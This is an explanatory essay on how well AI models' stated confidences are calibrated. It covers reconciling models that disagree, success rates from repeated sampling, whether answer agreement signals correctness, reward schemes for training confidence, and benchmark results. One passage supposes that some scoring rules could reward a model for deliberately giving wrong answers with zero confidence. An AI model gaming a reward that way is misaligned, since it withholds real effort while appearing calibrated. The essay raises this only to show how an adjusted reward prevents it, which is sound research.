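Even with a long list of groups, two multicalibrated models can give different confidences on many questions. A hospital may have two models that fit the data equally well on every group it has checked, yet often disagree. In *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert argue that this problem has a statistical solution, unlike the patient's, which they call the individual reference class problem. Their central point is that the cases on which the models disagree form a new group, and at least one model must be wrong about it.

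*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) turns this observation into a procedure. Suppose two rules, A and B, assign confidence to the same medical answers. Rule A's confidence depends only on whether a question is about the heart, and rule B's only on whether it is about a rare drug. The four kinds of question in the table are equally common.

| Kind of question | True accuracy | Rule A | Rule B | Both rules after reconciliation |
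|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Heart only | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Rare drug only | 70% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Rare heart drug | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Both rules are perfectly calibrated on average, and both have a Brier score of 0.20, so these scores give no reason to prefer either. But the rules differ by 20 points on questions that are only about the heart, so at least one must be 10 or more points off the accuracy there. Marked answers show that this accuracy is 70%, so both rules are wrong. Correcting them on these questions, and on questions that are only about rare drugs, lowers both Brier scores to 0.195 and makes the rules agree on every question.

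Suppose two models differ by more than some margin on a sizeable share of cases. The procedure splits these cases by which model gives the higher number and takes the larger set. The models' averages on that set differ by more than the margin, so at least one of them must differ from the true average by more than half the margin. The procedure corrects that model and looks for disagreement again. Each correction lowers the corrected model's Brier score, so the process must end, and it ends only when the models nearly agree.

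Roth and Tolbert estimate that it would take about 800 corrections and 34,000 cases to bring models with Brier scores of at most 0.1 within 5 points of each other on 95% of cases, with 95% certainty. These estimates leave out constant factors, so they indicate only the rough scale. The number of cases needed doesn't depend on how many features describe each case or how complicated the models are.

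Models trained in the usual way often disagree despite similar accuracy. Roth and colleagues explain that training normally restricts the search to one type of model, such as decision trees of limited depth. A reconciled model can be of a different type from both originals, so it can combine what both have learned.

This is a good answer to the worry that a hospital's choice between two models is arbitrary, but it assumes that both sides accept the same data. If one side tests on hospital questions and the other on trivia, each can be right about its own questions, so neither can refute the other.

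Roth and colleagues also say that the procedure guarantees only that the rules agree, not that they are right. In the table, both reconciled rules give 60% for the patient who asks about a rare heart drug, but the model is right on only 50% of such questions. A procedure that checks only for disagreement would miss this error, but an ordinary calibration check would now reveal it, because these are the only questions that still have a confidence of 60%.

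The guarantee also allows some disagreement to remain. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, who is among the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still differ. They concede that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. They suggest that, because few people are in this position, an institution could send such cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction is more favourable to the person.

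Rare combinations of features could easily end up in this remainder. In the earlier medical test, only 2 of the 5,000 questions, or 0.04%, were about rare heart drugs. Two models could agree closely on 95% of questions, as the guarantee requires, while one gave 95% confidence and the other 50% on every question about a rare heart drug. A hospital that noticed the difference could refer those few questions to a pharmacist, but it would have no reason to if both models gave 95%.

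## Does asking a model the same question many times give that question its own probability?

A hospital that doubts a 95% confidence on a question about a rare heart drug could ask the model that question 100 times and count the right answers. This would estimate the model's success rate on the question, the fraction of right answers that would emerge if the attempts went on forever:

success rate = P(answer is correct, given the question and the model).

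This frequency doesn't depend on any other question, but it still has a reference class, which consists of possible attempts by this model at this wording with these settings.

Yang and colleagues estimate success rates from 100 attempts per question. If the true rate is 50%, the estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so it will usually fall within 10 points of that rate. Getting within 5 points equally often would take about 385 attempts.

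A question's success rate can also change with settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, changed its average accuracy on trivia questions by less than a percentage point. But its success rate on a single question typically changed by about 14 points, more than chance alone would explain with 100 attempts.

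*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that paraphrasing a question also changed the sampled answers, more so for the chat version of Llama 2 than for the version without chat training. The patient's question therefore has no single success rate until someone specifies the wording, model and settings.

The most serious limitation is that counting right answers requires an answer key. A patient who doesn't know the correct dose can ask the model 100 times but can't tell how many of the answers are right. For a new question, someone has to predict the success rate, and capability calibration measures how close that prediction is to the actual rate.

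### Scoring confidence against one answer or many

Response calibration compares confidence with the outcome of one answer, while capability calibration compares it with the success rate. When both use squared error, the formula given earlier for the average Brier score on one question connects them, and Yang and colleagues prove it in a few steps. Let s be the confidence, r the success rate, and y the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The average of y is r, and y² equals y because y is always 0 or 1. The average of (s − y)² is therefore s² − 2sr + r, which we can rewrite as

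average loss on one answer = (s − r)² + r(1 − r).

The first term is the loss measured against the success rate. The second is the variance of correctness, which measures how much the outcome changes from one attempt to the next. The table shows the calculation for a question with a success rate of 0.7.

| Confidence | Loss if right (70% of attempts) | Loss if wrong (30%) | Average loss on one answer | Loss against success rate | Variance |
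|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The variance is the same for every confidence, so both losses rank these three in the same order on average. So for methods that see only the question, scoring against many attempts mainly removes noise. Yang and colleagues simulated how often a single pass through the questions would favour a different method. This could happen in 6 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset they studied. For gpt-oss-20b, it happened 12.3% of the time on one set of mathematics problems and 6.0% on another.

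The identity no longer holds if the confidence depends on the answer. A rule with access to the answer key would give 100% confidence to right answers and 0% to wrong ones, so its loss on single answers would be zero. But if the question's success rate is 70%, the rule's average loss against that rate would be 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Unless the success rate is 0% or 100%, no rule can have zero loss both on single answers and against the success rate.

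### Predicting the success rate

Yang and colleagues tested three small open-weight models on seven datasets covering factual questions, mathematics and general exams. They compared three ways to get a model's confidence before it answers. The first asks the model to state its chance of success. The second, called P(True), asks the model whether it can answer the question and uses the probability it assigns to "Yes". The third is a probe, a simple formula that predicts the success rate from the model's internal activations as it reads the question. The researchers fitted the probe to other questions whose success rates they had already measured.

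The table gives the average squared error on TriviaQA, with a randomly chosen confidence for comparison.

| Method | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | 0.275 | 0.287 | 0.264 |
| Stated confidence | 0.272 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| P(True) | 0.170 | 0.325 | 0.244 |
| Probe | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.103 |

The probe did best here and requires less computation than generating one word. But for gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence had a lower error than the probe on all five mathematics and exam datasets. Even the probe's squared error of 0.11 on trivia is large for a single question, because it corresponds to a typical gap of about 33 percentage points between the predicted and measured rates.

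A low squared error can be misleading on very hard questions. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the three models were right only 1.9%, 3.1% and 3.9% of the time. Always predicting zero would give a squared error no higher than those accuracies, because squaring a success rate between 0 and 1 never increases it. The probes' errors were 0.013, 0.031 and 0.026, which look excellent beside the trivia results. But the rank correlation between their predictions and the measured success rates was only 0.16, 0.03 and 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Stated confidence from gpt-oss-20b ordered the questions better, with a correlation of 0.33, but its squared error was 0.19 because the stated confidence was far too high overall.

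One use of a success rate is to predict whether repeated attempts will produce at least one right answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance of this in k tries is

1 − (1 − r)^k.

A model with a 5% success rate has a 96% chance of getting at least one right answer in 64 tries. A single attempt would probably be wrong, and someone who took the success rate to be zero on that basis would predict certain failure. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, predictions for 64 tries had typical errors of 21 to 39 points when based on a single outcome and 5 to 12 points when based on the probe. On AIME, a harder competition, the errors were 47 to 65 points for a single outcome and 24 to 55 points for the probe. Predictions from the measured success rates were almost perfect, as expected, because the researchers calculated both the predictions and the results they were compared with from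 the same kind of repeated attempts.

Success rates can also help a company decide how to divide computing power among questions. If a question has success rate r, then after k attempts, one more adds r(1 − r)^k to the chance of solving it. With a 70% success rate, the first three attempts add 70, 21 and 6.3 percentage points. With a 10% success rate, the first attempt adds 10 points, more than a third attempt at the easier question. Yang and colleagues found that using either stated confidence or probes to allocate attempts often worked better than giving every question the same number. Extra attempts help only if a person or program can recognise a right answer. A program often can in mathematics, but a patient cannot with a drug dose.

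### Agreement without an answer key

The patient can still check how often the answers agree. Suppose that 60 of the 100 answers are 5 mg, 25 are 10 mg, and the rest are scattered over other doses. Agreement, the share of answers that match the most common one, is 60%. The measured success rate is also 60% if the right dose is 5 mg, but it is 25% if the right dose is 10 mg and zero if it is a dose that never came up, and the patient can't tell from the answers which of these is the case.

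*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) popularized the use of agreement among sampled answers. It proposed sampling many answers and keeping the most common one, and reported that agreement was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports that agreement is calibrated on average when base models, which have learned only to predict text, answer directly. For example, among questions with 70% agreement, about 70% of the most common answers are right. The paper suggests that training removes the simplest calibration errors. If only 60% of those answers were right, the model could predict its training text better by lowering the probability of its most common answer whenever agreement was 70%. To learn that adjustment, the model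 must be able to predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing.

The theory therefore doesn't predict calibration when a model reasons at length before answering, because the model may not be able to predict its answer until it has finished reasoning. The theory also doesn't cover models that were further trained to follow instructions. In the experiments, agreement was not reliably calibrated in either case.

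Even when agreement is perfectly calibrated on average, it doesn't give each question's success rate, which is the chance that a randomly drawn answer is right. When 70% of the sampled answers to a question agree, the success rate is 70% if that most common answer is right and at most 30% if it is wrong. If the most common answer is right on 70% of such questions, as calibration requires, their average success rate is only between 49% and 58%.

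A model can agree strongly on a wrong answer only if it keeps repeating that answer. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) uses this to derive a threshold of agreement above which the most common answer must be right. The threshold is 50% if the most common wrong answer never makes up more than half of all the wrong answers, and 33% if it never makes up more than a third. But on questions where the models' most common answer was wrong, the paper found that errors were much more concentrated, and the threshold for the median question was between 67% and 75%, depending on the model. The patient couldn't apply such a threshold anyway, because you can't tell how the wrong answers are spread without knowing which answer is right.

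In the extreme case, a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a model's wrong default answer a self-consistent error when 15 random samples all match it in meaning. The success rate in such a sample is zero, although the true rate could plausibly be as high as 18%. In tests of nine models from two families, larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

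The researchers then tested ways of detecting errors. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on science questions, a measure based on disagreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors but 0.46 for self-consistent ones, slightly worse than chance. A probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.79 for self-consistent ones. Adding a probe of a second model that read the same answers raised the self-consistent figure to 0.87, possibly because different models often repeat different mistakes. When one model made a self-consistent error, another made the same one only 9.6% of the time.

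Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers collected by participants in a graduate computer science course, with 50 for each question. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the model, prompt and benchmark. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, gpt-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those. When a smaller model in the same family that reasoned step by step reached that level of agreement, its most common answer was wrong in 28% of cases. The participants did not record the exact model versions, but Ding repeated the main comparison on 48 questions with known versions and again found that gpt-4.1's answers agreed more but were no more accurate.

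These models are older, but reasoning does not remove the problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, changing nothing else. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the probability rose from 38% to 51%. The result held when Althoubi counted only questions the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

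Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which most attempts failed, from 37% to 14% on average. When a reasoning model's attempts agree, the answer may therefore be right more often overall, but disagreement gives less warning on the questions that remain difficult.

### When does variation reflect uncertainty?

Matta and colleagues state the assumption that would let us read a model's credence from repeated answers. At the chosen temperature, the model must give each answer with a frequency equal to its credence in that answer. For example, if its credence that the dose is 5 mg is 60%, it must answer 5 mg 60% of the time.

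We wouldn't expect someone trying to be right to choose answers in proportion to their confidence in each. A doctor who is 60% confident that 5 mg is the correct dose should answer 5 mg every time, so the doctor's answers would all agree despite considerable uncertainty. If the doctor instead gave each answer in proportion to their confidence in it, and those confidence levels matched the true chances, they would be right less often.

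Temperature gives another reason to doubt the assumption. Suppose a model answers in one word and, at a temperature of 1, gives one option a probability of 70% and the other 30%. At a temperature of 0.5, the standard formula squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives 84% and 16%. At 0.25, they become 97% and 3%. The model has received no new evidence, so its credence presumably hasn't changed, and the assumption can hold for at most one of these temperatures.

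The success rate counts correct answers, so it requires no assumption about credence. That assumption is needed only to interpret variation in the answers as a sign of what the model believes. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes rewarding models for agreement between correct answers and discouraging agreement on wrong ones, without asking for a stated confidence. Even if agreement doesn't measure belief, such training could make it a better sign of correctness on similar questions, but it can't guarantee that the model's most common answer to a new question is right.

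### The answer a user has received

Suppose the right dose is 5 mg and the model gives it in 70% of attempts. One patient asks and gets 5 mg, while another gets 10 mg. The success rate is 70% for both, because they asked the same model the same question. That rate would be a sensible confidence before either answer appeared, but it is not the probability that 10 mg is the right dose.

A model's reasoning and answer can give further evidence about whether the answer is right. *CALIBER* has a model state its confidence once before it reasons and again after it answers. One example question says that one person catches flu and 196 people have been infected after two rounds, and asks how many people each person infected per round. The model's first confidence was 80%. It then wrote an equation with no whole-number solution, guessed 14, and lowered its confidence to 30%. The right answer is 13.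 A reader who saw the failed equation would also have had reason to lower their confidence, even without knowing how often the model gets the question right.

Choosing the most common of several answers changes the probability of being right again. If each attempt has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of five independent attempts will be right about 84% of the time. So 70% is the wrong probability for the majority answer, even if it is exactly the model's success rate on a single attempt.

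### Learning a probability from right and wrong outcomes

A model can learn to state confidences such as 70% even if every training outcome is simply right or wrong. Suppose it cannot usefully distinguish between ten questions, so it gives them all the same confidence, and it gets seven right. A confidence of 70% minimises the average squared error on them. More generally, squared error is lowest when the confidence equals the probability of being right given the information the model uses. Training finds this probability by pooling questions that the model treats as similar, so its confidence on a new question is based on other questions.

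Repeated attempts make the training outcomes less noisy but do not remove this dependence. Yang and colleagues found that probes trained on success rates estimated from 10 attempts per question worked about as well as probes trained on rates from 100 attempts. The probes used a different loss that also rewards predicting the true probability.

The choice of training questions mattered much more. For gpt-oss-20b, a probe trained on SimpleQA had a squared error of 0.85 on GSM8K, where the model was right 96% of the time. A probe trained on GSM8K had an error of 0.86 on SimpleQA, where accuracy was 4%. Random confidence would have had an error of about 0.3 on both. The probes did better on questions more similar to those they were trained on. One trained on competition mathematics had an error of 0.032 on GSM8K, close to the 0.029 of the probe trained on GSM8K. This is the reference class problem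 again, with the training questions as the reference class.

Training can also teach the model to produce useful confidence itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely when they earn a higher reward. The reward for an answer with outcome y and stated confidence q is

reward = y − (q − y)².

If the model gives an answer with confidence q, it earns 1 − (1 − q)² when the answer is right and loses q² when it is wrong. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². An answer with a 70% chance of being right can therefore earn 0.49 on average, while one with a 40% chance can earn only 0.16. So the model gains nothing by choosing a bad answer just because it can be certain that the answer is wrong.

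Some scoring rules that reward honest probabilities can still give a deliberately wrong answer a higher expected reward than a real attempt. If the usual logarithmic score replaced squared error, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of about −0.31 even with the best confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitably adjusted version of their reward avoids this problem for any scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities and limits the size of the penalty.

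They acknowledge that once a model has given an answer, the objective probability that the answer is right is 0 or 1. The p in their theorem therefore has to reflect what a predictor with limited information or computing power can infer about the answer, and it need not equal the success rate on the question.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. For some questions, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37. Adding the confidence reward gave 62.1% accuracy and reduced the ECE to 0.03. The AUROC was only 0.69, so the model was much better calibrated on average than at separating right answers from wrong ones. Missing paragraphs may have been an easy clue for grouping questions, and most users' questions would lack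 such a clue.

On six other datasets, the average ECE was 0.21, still a large error but substantially better than the 0.46 after training on correctness alone. The model could also be highly confident in contradictory answers. The researchers sampled several answers to the same question, averaged the model's confidence in each distinct answer, and added up the averages. Only one answer could be right, so the total should not have exceeded 100%. It clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on other datasets.

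*CALIBER* trains a model's confidence before reasoning to match the share of right answers among 32 attempts at the question, and its confidence after answering to match whether that answer was right. It also rewards the model for being right, so the model cannot do well simply by giving bad answers with low confidence.

On mathematics problems similar to the training data, the 7-billion-parameter version had an ECE of 0.028 for its second confidence. Under the same conditions, a version of the method from Damani and colleagues had an ECE of 0.092, and the best method with only one confidence had 0.059. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the ECE was almost the same as the best alternative's (0.022 against 0.023), but that alternative barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

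The researchers also swapped the targets, training the first confidence on single outcomes and the second on success rates. The swap slightly lowered the smaller model's ECE on mathematics but raised ECE for both models on the three other datasets. On trivia, for example, the larger model's ECE was 0.11 with the original targets and 0.26 with the swapped ones. This is good evidence that matching the target to the available information can help, but the comparison covers only the confidence given after the answer.

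The first confidence worked much less well in the larger model. On SimpleQA, it averaged 87.8% before right answers and 87.6% before wrong ones, although the model was right only about 5% of the time. Part of the difficulty may come from this form of reinforcement learning, which compares the rewards of different attempts at one question. All those attempts share the same target success rate, so if they also state similar first confidences, their rewards barely differ and the model has little to learn from. The researchers added an initial stage that trained only the first confidence, because otherwise it collapsed to a few values. They measured success rates with 32 attempts per training question, but the larger model still did not learn to predict them for the unfamiliar SimpleQA questions.

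## How well do current models' confidences hold up below the average?

Several recent studies report models' confidence in enough detail to check calibration below the overall average. Most measure group calibration, with questions grouped by difficulty, type or language. A few compare a model's confidence in its answers to logically related questions, which can expose a mistake without an answer key.

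In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 11 models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The size and direction of the gap varied across six sets of questions. The models tended to be overconfident when judging whether a supplied answer was true and on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

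### Difficulty

Logic puzzles and science trivia differ in more than difficulty, so the same study includes LifeEval, which varies only difficulty. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for people of that sex who have reached that age, so LifeEval is a rare direct test of calibration on each question.

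The models were underconfident with a 20-year margin but overconfident with a one-year margin, where their confidence averaged 34.2% and their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being right.

| Models on LifeEval | Average confidence | Average chance of being right | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 | 0.73 |
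| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The slope measures how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty. A model that gave the same confidence at every margin would have a slope of about 1. Claude Haiku 3's slope was close to that, so its confidence barely changed with difficulty. The reasoning models mostly adjusted their confidence for difficulty.

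Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. The rule that gives 70% to easy and hard questions alike shows the effect even though it is calibrated on average, so the effect can come from poor discrimination without any general tendency to exaggerate. Poor discrimination is hard to excuse on LifeEval, though, because the question states the margin.

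Newer models have similar trouble with long chains of reasoning. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models 41 tasks about invented financial documents, three times each, and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. When all the documents were relevant, GPT-5.6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time.

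| Linked look-ups the task was designed to need | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy | 100% | 92.6% | 76.5% | 66.7% |

Since no confidence was below 90%, the model must have been at least 23 points overconfident on the longest tasks and at most 10 points underconfident on the shortest. However, only seven tasks had five look-ups, so a single task could change the accuracy on them by 14 points.

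Claude Fable 5 looks much better calibrated on its most confident answers. In the same condition, its answers with at least 90% confidence averaged 94.5% confidence and 94.8% accuracy. The 20 answers with confidence in the 80s averaged 86.2% confidence, but only 65% were right. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, answers in the top range became overconfident by 4.6 points, and the 26 answers in the 80s were overconfident by 20 points.

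Some of this overconfidence comes from grading errors. For example, the automatic grader marked "$8.4M" wrong where the answer key had "$8.4 million". Accepting such equivalents turned 46 wrong answers into right ones, out of nearly 1,500 across all models and both conditions. Sánchez found that 72% of the wrong answers given with irrelevant documents present had a confidence of 80% or more, but this share fell to about half under a provisional regrading. Confident errors remained under every scoring method, so the problem is real, but its size is uncertain.

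Unsolved mathematics is harder still. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its chance for each. They excluded 13, mostly because the conjectures had already been solved or had no clear true-or-false statement. The model then worked on the remaining 87.

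| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model solved 9 of the 87 conjectures, which is remarkable for open problems but far below the 54 that its estimates implied. The estimates were still useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 to which it gave a 75% or higher chance, and 5 of the other 70.

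Selecting only high estimates would not make a calibrated model look overconfident, because calibration has to hold at each confidence level. But asking for 100 such problems may have made the model look overconfident, if it raised its estimates to fill the list. The nine successes also include a group of three linked problems and another of two, so the ranking rests on fewer than nine independent successes.

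### Type of question

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 of each of four types. Some require imagining how objects move, some require precise arithmetic, and some ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The last type is practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times and stated the probability that each answer was right.

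One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. The last column of the table shows what the Brier score would be, at the same accuracy, if every answer were given a confidence equal to that accuracy.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
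| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The top three Brier scores are almost equal, but for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right more often, while the volunteer was better at judging which answers were right. One volunteer cannot represent people in general, but the comparison shows that a pooled score can hide this difference.

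The researchers also compare the models with someone who guesses at random with 25% confidence, which gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse. This comparison is a little harsh, because a random guesser is wrong so often that low confidence earns a good Brier score. Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than the guesser, but better than it would have by stating its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both baselines, so their users would have done better to ignore the stated confidences and assume the model's average accuracy each time.

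Nearly all the models did well on arithmetic and were suitably confident in their answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about moving objects and remembered words but slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions, so pooling the four types of question hides part of its error. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four.

The better models usually gave about 25% confidence on the unknowable questions but were right much more often than that. This is a mistake if confidence should match accuracy, but may not be if it should match the model's evidence. If some kiosk colours are more common than others, a model could reasonably be more than 25% confident in one of them. If the models had no such clue and were lucky on these 50 questions, 25% fitted their evidence. Running the test three times can't show which explanation is right, because each run uses the same questions.

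Specialised questions can also reveal differences between models with similar accuracy. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a test of 200 radiology cases. Sixteen models rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could also answer "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earned full points if it was right and lost the same number if it was wrong.

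A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists. Under this scoring, a fully confident answer gains points on average whenever it is more likely right than wrong. The score therefore depends heavily on recognising which answers are less than 50% likely to be right, and much less on whether a confidence should be 70% or 90%.

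A model's decision to answer or abstain is a crude statement of confidence, and developers sometimes report it when they don't report probabilities. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 compares the model with Mythos 5 on factual questions, without access to outside sources. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

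### Language

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence across more than 100 languages. The study tested eight families of open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial models. It defined confidence as the probability that a model assigned to the option it chose. The table covers five of the families on MMMLU, a version of the MMLU exam questions translated by humans into other languages.

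| Model | ECE in English | Average ECE in other languages | AUROC in English | Average AUROC in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Aya | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Olmo3 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

All eight model families separated right answers from wrong ones better in English, and all but Olmo3 were also better calibrated in English. Among the other seven, Qwen3's calibration worsened the least outside English. Its training text covers 119 languages, while LLaMA3's training concentrates on English.

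The "other languages" figure averages over languages with very different results. LLaMA3's ECE was 0.11 in Portuguese, 0.26 in German and 0.42 in Chinese. It was only 0.08 in Yoruba, but the model answered just 27.4% of those questions correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its AUROC in Yoruba was 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, so the low ECE probably means only that its confidence was about as low as its accuracy.

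Rescaling all of LLaMA3's confidences with one temperature, regardless of language, barely changed its average ECE on new questions, from 0.22 to 0.23. Zhou and colleagues then read the model's confidence from earlier stages of its processing, because the final stage seems to favour English. Choosing the stages for each language lowered the ECE to 0.06, and fitting a further correction for each language lowered it to 0.03. This group calibration requires marked answers in every language, and it doesn't guarantee calibration on narrower groups, such as medical questions in German.

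The gap also appears in stated confidence, not just in confidence read from option probabilities. On open-ended trivia questions, LLaMA3's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.27 in English and an average of 0.41 in the other languages.

### Confidence in related questions

All the results so far except LifeEval's compare confidence with a count of right answers in some group. Logic provides another check. Suppose someone asks a model which city the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born in. The model must first identify the architect as Jørn Utzon, then recall that he was born in Copenhagen. Asking where Utzon was born removes the first step.

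Suppose the model knows that Utzon was the architect but is 80% confident in its answer to the full question and only 60% confident in its answer to the easier one. "Per question" here means that confidence should match the evidence, and no evidence could justify this pair. Even without checking where Utzon was born, we know that at least one of the two confidences must be wrong by 10 points or more.

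A pooled score can miss the error completely. In this invented example, a model answers 200 such pairs:

| | Confidence in full question | Accuracy | Confidence in easier question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs in the wrong order | 80% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| 100 pairs in the right order | 60% | 50% | 80% | 90% |

The model gets 160 of 200 answers right at 80% confidence and 120 of 200 right at 60%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though half the pairs are incoherent.

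Matta and colleagues call this requirement entailment monotonicity. They tested it on 1,500 questions with Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open-weights reasoning model, and measured the model's confidence by the agreement among 16 sampled answers. On 31.0% of the questions, the model was less confident in an easier version that supplied the true answer to the first step. Smaller tests gave rates of 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 28% for Llama 3.3 70B and 40% for Llama 3 8B, with standard errors of about 7 or 8 points.

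The 31% figure probably overstates how often the model's beliefs are incoherent. Sixteen samples give a noisy estimate, so two equal levels of agreement could easily appear in the wrong order. And agreement measures belief only if the model answers in proportion to its credence.

The test's logic has another problem. The order of the two confidences holds only if the model has the first step right, but Matta and colleagues treat it as guaranteed by how the dataset is built. Suppose the model is 80% sure that Frank Gehry designed the opera house and certain that Gehry was born in Toronto. It should then be 80% confident that the architect was born in Toronto. If it is only 60% confident about Utzon's birthplace, it is wrong about the architect but still coherent. Counting only questions on which the model reliably identifies the first answer would remove this problem.

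A model can also pass the test without informative confidence. When Qwen stated its confidence in words, the order was wrong on only 4.9% of questions, because nearly every confidence was close to 100% and two confidences of 100% are never in the wrong order. Confidences of 100% also satisfy the rule that confidence in the full question should equal the product of the confidences in its two steps, since 1 = 1 × 1. On obscure factual questions, these stated confidences had a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.78 and an AUROC of 0.56. Agreement between samples did much better, with an error of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.83.

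Another coherence test does detect a model that is always certain. Confidences in different answers to the same question should total at most 100%, but on factual questions Qwen's stated confidences totaled roughly 600% on average.

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) ask models separately for the probability that something will succeed and the probability that it will fail. The 60 scenarios, such as whether someone passes an exam, are invented, so the answers can't be checked against real outcomes. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but their sum averaged 110% for GPT-5.4 and about 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the scenario stated the success rate, every model repeated it and the discrepancy disappeared.

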